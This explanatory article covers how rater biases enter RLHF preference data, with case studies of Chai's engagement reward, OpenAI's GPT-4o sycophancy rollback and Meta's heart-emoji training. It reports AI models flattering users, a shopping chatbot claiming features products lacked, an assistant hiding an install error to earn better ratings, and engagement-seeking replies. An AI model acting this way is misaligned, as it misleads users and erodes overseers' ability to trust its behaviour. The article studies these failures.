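# Filtering biased human ratings out of the preference data used to train AI assistants

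## How ratings become a training signal, and how bias enters it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people's ratings of their answers. Developers show people some answers, record which ones they prefer, and train the assistant to produce more like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People tend to favour answers that agree with them, run long or look polished, and an assistant trained on their ratings learns the same biases. Developers have therefore tried to find the biased ratings and remove them, give them less weight, or correct for them afterwards. This is difficult because a rating that looks biased to a developer may accurately express what the person wanted.

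### From answers to scores

Training starts from a language model that can already hold a conversation. The model picks its words partly at random, so the developer can sample two or more different answers to the same prompt. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user of a product, then compares them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common formats as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale that rules out ties. Developers often reduce the result to which answer won. Many products also offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under single answers. All these records make up the preference data, which is expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches.

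Raters cannot judge every answer that the assistant produces in training, so the developer fits a second model to stand in for them. This reward model (some laboratories call it a preference model) is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The link between those numbers and people's votes is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

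P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Solving the formula for that difference gives the reward gap implied by a vote, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 raters in 100 choose A, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If 80 choose A, it is about 1.39.

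To fit the reward model, the developer uses it to score both answers in each recorded pair, then computes a loss of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is an answer's score. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets wrong. Over many pairs, the model learns whatever features of an answer help predict that raters will choose it.

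The last step trains the assistant itself, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from straying from the starting model. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes towards high scores against that penalty. Raters take no part in this step, so they can't object when the reward model scores an answer wrongly.

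Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy until it assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer in each pair than to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also adjusts the policy without a separate reward model, but it uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual answers instead of pairs.

Developers now train AI assistants using written specifications and synthetic data as well as human ratings. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a new "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its July 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 5. Outsiders do not know how the leading laboratories balance human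 and synthetic data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the objection that human feedback will matter less as training shifts to tasks a computer can check. They leave that question open, but note that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### Noise and bias

Some rating errors are random noise, with no particular direction. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but one label in five is reversed because a rater misread the screen or clicked the wrong button. Out of every 100 votes, A keeps 64 of its 80 and gains 4 of B's 20, so the recorded vote is 68/32. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still wins, and collecting more votes makes its lead clearer.

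A developer who knows how often labels are reversed can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected version of the DPO loss which, for a single pair, amounts to subtracting the error rate from the vote share and rescaling: (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.80. At an error rate of 50%, the divisor is zero and the labels carry no information. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

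Collecting more data reduces the effect of random noise, but it makes a reward model learn a bias more reliably. Suppose raters would split evenly between a plain answer and a flattering one, except that one in ten always chooses the flattering one. Out of every 100 votes, the flattering answer gets those 10 plus half of the other 90, so it wins 55/45. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a reward gap of about 0.20. With 100 votes, chance alone moves the result by about five points, so a developer might take 55/45 for a tie. With 10,000 votes, chance moves it by only half a point, and the reward model learns the flattering answer's advantage with near certainty. Correcting for random reversals also increases the effect of the bias. A developer who mistook the one biased rater in ten for a 10% error rate would adjust 55/45 to about 56/44, raising the gap from 0.20 to 0.25.

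A modest bias changes which answer wins mainly when unbiased raters are almost evenly split. If 80% of them prefer the plain answer, it still wins with 72% of the whole vote. If only 53% do, the flattering answer wins, because the plain answer needs about 56% of the unbiased raters. Raters' labels are also least reliable in much the same cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noisy labels throughout the public preference datasets it examines, and more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

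Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give the same arithmetic in general form in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The vote moves by the share of ratings affected by a bias multiplied by how far the bias shifts those ratings. As an illustration, if 20% of ratings shift by 15 points, an even vote becomes 53/47 and the reward gap is 0.12. The paper is about the hypothesis that stressful working conditions push annotators towards comforting answers, but nobody has yet measured such a shift in preference data.

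An aggregate vote conceals how a bias is spread among raters. If one rater in ten always picks flattery and the rest split evenly, the result is 55/45, the same as when a whole workforce leans towards flattery by five points. A developer could restore an even vote in the first case by removing the biased tenth, but in the second there is no particular group to remove. Agreement among raters also proves little if they share an employer, a set of instructions and a working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, would carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Quality checks that look for disagreement would miss a bias that raters share.

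If the population of raters is biased, the reward learned from their ratings will be biased too, even with unlimited data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training can then increase the bias.

### Where the lean comes from

The best-known source of bias is raters' preference for agreement. For example, a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a rater prefers the reply that agrees over the one that names Canberra. An assistant that learns from such choices drifts towards sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the rater may share the user's mistake, or may know better and still find the agreeable reply kinder. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right,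 ratings from thumbs-up buttons are especially prone to this bias, since the person who presses the button has nearly always written the prompt.

Length and polish influence even raters who have no stake in the question, so a two-sentence answer can lose to five tidy paragraphs that contain the same fact. In a table of common errors in preference data, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful and the tendency of raters to prefer answers that are fluent but wrong. Lambert adds that the opening of an answer can disproportionately influence the choice. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, which makes sense because a program can count words, while detecting sycophancy requires some idea of what the user believes and whether it is true.

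Raters also judge before they know how the advice turns out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation by a language model playing the customer. People then used the chatbot to shop for items that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Their immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5, but the average fell to 2.65 once buyers had learned whether the item met the requirement. The experimenters let buyers return the item to measure regret, and found a regret rate of 64%.

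When raters have to guess how things will turn out, the answer they are rating influences their guess. Without that influence, they should guess too high about as often as too low. But a chatbot that describes a laptop's battery as superb makes the customer expect a good purchase, and the customer rates the conversation with that expectation in mind. Liang and colleagues base their explanation on this effect, arguing that training on such ratings rewards whatever raises hopes. In their simulations, customer satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, and the chatbot began claiming features that the products lacked.

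A rater may also be unable to see what the assistant did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that tries to install software for a user and fails. In one run the error message appears on the screen, and in another the assistant has redirected it to where the user will never look. A user who takes a clean screen as a good sign gives the better rating to the run that hid the failure. Lang and colleagues prove, for an idealised rater, that if the policy that is best by such ratings falls short of the true optimum, it must appear to perform better than it does, spend effort on making a good impression, or both. A pessimistic user, who takes a clean screen as a sign of trouble, would not reward the hidden error, so the direction of the bias depends on what raters assume about the things they cannot see.

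Some raters have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who gave the same exchange, a "Hello" from the user and a stock greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Random answers like these would count as noise. They become bias when something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers, sways raters with no opinion in the same direction. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the raters who contradicted themselves most also leaned in one direction.

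### Where a developer can step in

A developer can drop raters whose ratings look unreliable (filtering) or give their ratings less weight (discounting). Developers can also filter or discount a single comparison and leave the rest of that rater's work unchanged. For ratings from a live product, it often makes sense to filter or discount whole conversations. A judge model, which is a language model that assesses answers or ratings in place of a person, can read a whole transcript and discard it if the assistant seems to have manipulated the user into approving.

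Reward correction changes the reward score and leaves the data as it is, for instance by subtracting a penalty for length or for agreeing with a false claim. It can correct a bias that every rater shares, which removing raters cannot do. However, it requires a measurable sign of the bias, and a length penalty also lowers the scores of answers that needed to be long.

The last option is to ask for ratings later. Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. People's immediate rating of this chatbot was 3.69, only slightly lower than the first chatbot's, and their rating once they knew how the purchase had turned out was 3.71. The regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the first chatbot. But shopping for a stated requirement is a favourable case, because the buyer can later find out whether the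 advice was good.

Most conversations offer no such fact, and in those conversations all of these remedies are limited because a label records which answer won but not why. For example, a user who wants help with a condolence note may prefer the warmer of two drafts. The warmth may be what the note needed, or it may have distracted the user from a clumsy sentence, but the preference data contain the same entry either way. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides from the website of Lambert's book, describes preferences as dependent on context and framing, and as many-sided but reduced to one number.

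The same doubt applies to the one rater in ten who always picks the flattering answer. The reward gap of 0.20 is an error if these raters choose out of vanity or inattention, but if they work better with encouragement, it reflects their share of the vote, and deleting their ratings overrules them. Consistency checks can't distinguish these cases. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, and each can apply that meaning consistently.

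A developer would like to know the rater's reflective preference, which is what the person would favour if they were informed, not deceived, and had time to think. Choices alone cannot in general reveal it, so the developer has to add something from outside the data, such as a fact about the product, a second rating a week later, a judge model's opinion, or an assumption that length should not count. That last assumption will be wrong for a user who asked for every detail.

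## Chai and GPT-4o: two chatbots trained on users' reactions

A company with a popular chatbot can get ratings more cheaply from its users than from paid annotators. Users react to answers by pressing a button, asking for a different answer, continuing the conversation or leaving. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, published an early account of training on such reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the updated model within days because it flattered people so much.

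### Chai's reward for keeping users talking

Chai's chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, and by 2023 the app had millions of daily users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues treated engagement as the purpose of such a product. Ranking tens of thousands of answers by hand would have been slow and expensive, and they thought annotators would struggle to judge how engaging an answer was, so they labelled answers by what users did next.

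Irvine and colleagues mainly labeled answers by whether the user kept talking. In the simplest version, an answer counts as engaging (1) if the user sends another message and unengaging (0) if the conversation stops there. In a conversation with ten answers, the first nine get a 1 and the last gets a 0, whatever they contain. A stricter version requires two more messages, so the last two answers get a 0. They also tried a label based on the app's retry button, which replaces an answer with a new one, and another based on the star ratings that the app requested for 5% of answers.

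The reward model was a small language model that predicted the label from the recent conversation and a candidate answer. The chatbot wrote four candidate answers to each message, and the app sent the user the one with the highest score. Chai used this method, called best-of-N sampling, instead of retraining the chatbot with the reward model. The optimisation pressure is fairly mild, because the reward model can only pick from answers that the chatbot would sometimes have written anyway. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by about 14% but took four times as much computation.

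Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Short tests ran for at least twelve hours and counted the messages that users sent per conversation. Longer tests followed groups of new users for thirty days to see who came back. One of these compared three reward models with a version of the chatbot that had none:

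| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Rate of retries | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry the answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have come back on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% increase would raise that to 13%. Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. In other tests, their approach lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

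### What a longer conversation leaves out

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. A likely explanation is that users retry when they dislike a particular answer, whereas a conversation can end for reasons unrelated to the answers. The star ratings fit this explanation. Reward models that predicted whether an answer would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, but one that predicted four-star ratings added only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the answers they rated, so the top rating barely distinguished good answers from ordinary ones. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad answers mattered more than seeking out the best-rated ones.

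None of these figures measure whether users were better off. A reply that offended the user gets the same continuation label, 0, as one that fully answered their question. A cliffhanger gets a 1, and so does a reply that makes a lonely person feel guilty about leaving. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the replies say. When Chai delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and with a two-second delay they became 6% shorter.

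Return visits have the same weakness over a longer period. People may come back to a chatbot because it helps them, because they have grown fond of it, or because they find it hard to stop. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated this by surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studying 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times reconstruction, report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone. But a company that took heavy use as evidence of benefit would have been wrong about these users. The researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues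 considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the suggestion made no progress for months.

Engagement is easier to defend as a training label for Chai than for a general assistant. If someone opens Chai for a gripping story and sends twice as many messages, they probably got what they wanted. A general assistant may best help someone asking about a rash by answering briefly and suggesting they see a doctor.

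### How thumbs ratings tipped GPT-4o

By April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT for purposes that included homework and medical questions. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) also describes more serious behaviour, in which the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

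OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. A model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal carries. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also contributed.

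OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It hasn't published the weights it gave each reward, but invented numbers can show how changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one on the primary reward and two points higher on the thumbs reward. With weights of 0.80 and 0.20, the flattering answer scores 0.40 lower overall (−0.80 + 0.40). Suppose also that each of three changes shifts 0.05 of the weight from the primary reward to the thumbs reward. After any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.25 lower. After all three, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35 and the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, so training starts to make flattery more likely.

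Users' preferences had already shaped GPT-4o before this update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a shift within OpenAI from professionals' evaluations towards user feedback. ChatGPT regularly showed people two answers and asked which they preferred, collecting millions of choices a day. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". According to the report, early versions trained heavily on this data did not do appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the user signals could make the model unsafe, but people liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept relying on those signals in later updates.

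### The decision to launch

The updated model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, in which a model responds to a fixed set of prompts, and in A/B tests with a small number of users. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec included a rule against it. Some of the company's expert testers, who try out each new model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it described in its post-mortem as "the wrong call".

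Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many versions of the update and put the best few through A/B tests. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. By then, the product team treated the return rate as an important measure of success. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and praised users too much, but OpenAI chose it because of its metrics.

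OpenAI's post-mortem is compatible with this account of the role of return rates. It doesn't mention them by name, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure. The two accounts differ more on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true, since a Slack channel may not count as a formal flag, but the employees' version makes it harder to dismiss the warning as a vague feeling.

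The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same user judgement as the reward did. If people tend to approve of flattery when they press a thumbs-up button, they will also tend to approve of it in a test. A good result then shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the answers improved. HH raised even return rates, which seem more independent because coming back the next day takes more than a moment's pleasure.

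The public complaints are also biased, because they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. The people in the A/B test had liked HH, and most users might have kept it if asked. OpenAI overruled the testers' ratings on the grounds that it was responsible for interpreting them correctly.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that GPT-4o wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. This quickly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On Monday 28 April the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that on Tuesday chief executive Sam Altman announced the rollback was complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day.

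The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. Going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Milder sycophancy therefore continued through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A collection of cases can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. HH is unlikely to account for many of the cases, since it was available for only a few days.

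### Remedies around the ratings

OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that would have helped depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Asking users a month later whether the advice they got was good might have exposed HH's flaws, but counting how many came back the next day made it look like the best candidate.

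In the post-mortem, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its checks, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial phase for users who volunteered to give feedback.

OpenAI also changed its training to reduce sycophancy, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which was published in August with the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI scored how sycophantic the model's responses were in conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, and a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers scored 0.040.

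A model will usually improve on a test that resembles its training, so measurements from real conversations are better evidence. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These figures depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, and the system card doesn't say how the scoring distinguished flattery from warmth. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and many of them wanted GPT-4o back.

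OpenAI also kept learning from users. GPT-5 launched with a router, which chooses the model that answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included people's preferences between answers and when they switched models by hand. The same month, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how. OpenAI said it cared less about how long people spent in the product than about whether they got what they came for. It said it still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

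But OpenAI soon came under commercial pressure to increase use of ChatGPT. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now enjoy its benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump".

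OpenAI's safety documents from 2026 describe further checks on finished models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used automatic labelling to estimate how often it would produce forbidden content. A similar test for sycophancy would avoid the weakness of the A/B test, because it examines the model's behaviour in real conversations without relying on whether users liked it. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. Neither document presents these checks as a remedy for biased ratings.

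Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. This standard covers the model's conduct, so a developer who accepts it still has to decide what to do with a thumbs-up for an answer that doesn't meet it.

The remedies that OpenAI has described in any detail leave the ratings as they are. They change how much weight the ratings carry, add another reward to counteract them, or test the model afterwards. The GPT-5 system card does mention filtering training data, but to remove personal information and harmful content. OpenAI has not explained its change to how it uses feedback, which could include filtering.

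### Meta's attempt at filtering

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's attempt to filter users' reactions when training a chatbot on heart emojis. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and did so for about one answer in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model to predict the hearts, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train versions of Llama 3. Every version used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

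In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%, from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 answers. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety scores fell at both. The models became bubblier and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

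The models also learned to say goodbye. People often gave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the higher weight. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Chai's continuation label, which was also meant to measure satisfaction, would have discouraged this because a goodbye that ends a conversation gets a 0.

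Meta used its filter against a different bias. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right, so the reward model learned to penalise proper refusals. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data, but this reduced the bias only marginally. They kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

Meta doesn't explain why the filter did so little. One possible reason is that the bias consisted mostly of users not giving hearts to refusals. Removing some of those refusals wouldn't add any that had hearts, so the remaining data would still teach the reward model that hearts go to cheerful, obliging messages. A filter for flattery might work better, because users do give approval to flattering answers, and a developer can remove those ratings. Meta didn't test this, and neither Chai nor OpenAI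 has reported trying it.

### Is the signal worth having?

Users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and there are far more of them than any company could buy from annotators. They also come from people with real problems to solve. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so their ratings reflect what researchers think users should want. In Meta's data, reactions were correlated with later behaviour. New users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in their second week. Those whose share of thumbs-down ratings was ten points higher had 7% worse odds. Because these correlations are with return visits, the doubts about what return visits mean apply to them too.

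Meta's reward model also predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave them hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to help decide which models to release, but only together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They say the score alone would mostly measure positive tone.

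OpenAI defends thumbs data by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good argument for using thumbs-down ratings, but it doesn't justify using thumbs-up ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote after the post-mortem that including thumbs-up ratings at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. A developer could train on complaints alone, although people also complain about correct answers they don't like. Chai's results offer some support for this approach, since predicting retries improved retention more than predicting longer conversations did.

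Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, objected to engagement as a goal. She became concerned in 2020, when some users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. She tested how the technology responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other employees had argued in 2020 that adults should be free to use such an app. Krueger's objection is strongest when users are in no state to judge what a chatbot is doing to them, while the case for free choice depends on users knowing what they are choosing.

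## Raters who favour agreement: how sycophancy grows, and a penalty against it

OpenAI thought that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Researchers have looked for a bias towards agreement in public preference data and in experiments with people. Shapira and colleagues have worked out how training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency in the model, and have derived a penalty meant to stop this.

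### How far raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about the same as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of winning, and truthfulness also helped. The bias is modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A 56/44 vote gives a reward gap of 0.24 between the two answers.

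Some of that agreement was deserved, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They used a judge model to label the user's claim with categories such as valid, invalid or contested, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from different models, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, they were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

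Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it by two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters pick the answer they personally like, whereas Community Alignment may encourage people to think about values. If so, a developer could reduce the bias by changing who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

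Rewarding agreement could also teach sycophancy even if all the agreement in the dataset is deserved. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems in which the user offers a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

Raters also have trouble recognising a well-written falsehood. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers without internet access two replies to each, one that explained the mistake and one that argued persuasively for it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the persuasive falsehood 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model chose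 the falsehood 95% of the time across the whole set.

### What people think of an assistant that takes their side

Those crowd workers had no personal stake in the misconceptions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people asking for advice about their own behaviour. They first put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

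Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. Each participant saw only one kind of reply.

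In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

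People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chats and one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they also trusted the source 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. A developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would be training it to discourage apologies. The experiments had no neutral reply, though, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from enjoying endorsement and how much from disliking criticism.

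Raters also respond to tone. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), participants rated comments written by people and versions reworded to sound more receptive to the asker. The rewording left the conclusion unchanged but raised the average quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. It made less difference to answers written by AI models, which were already more receptive. Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a desire to feel heard, which an assistant can satisfy while telling the user they are wrong.

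In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have reported accurately what they wanted, but it would be a mistake to treat their choice as a judgement of the advice.

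Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* study, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them, which would be a reason to respect their ratings. But many participants described the sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair". The other person in the quarrel also has a stake in the answer and doesn't get to rate it.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. Shapira and colleagues define an indicator A(x, y) that equals 1 if answer y endorses the belief in prompt x, and 0 if y corrects that belief. The indicator measures only agreement, whether or not the belief is true. They define a model's sycophancy as the average of A over its answers to prompts that convey a false belief.

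The base policy is the model from which this stage of training starts. In the idealised case where training finds the exact optimum, the trained policy is:

trained(y | x) = base(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and β is the optimisation pressure. Z(x) is the average of e^(β·r) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 20% of the base model's answers agree with the user about the muscle, and these score 0.20 higher than the corrections, which is the gap a 55/45 vote produces. If the corrections score zero and β is 5, each agreeing answer has a weight of e^(5 × 0.20), or 2.72, and each correction has a weight of 1. The agreeing share becomes (0.20 × 2.72) / (0.20 × 2.72 + 0.80), or about 40%, so a 55/45 vote has doubled the rate of agreement. At β = 1 the share would be 23%, and at β = 10 it would be 65%.

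Theorem 1 expresses the same change in general form:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z(x)

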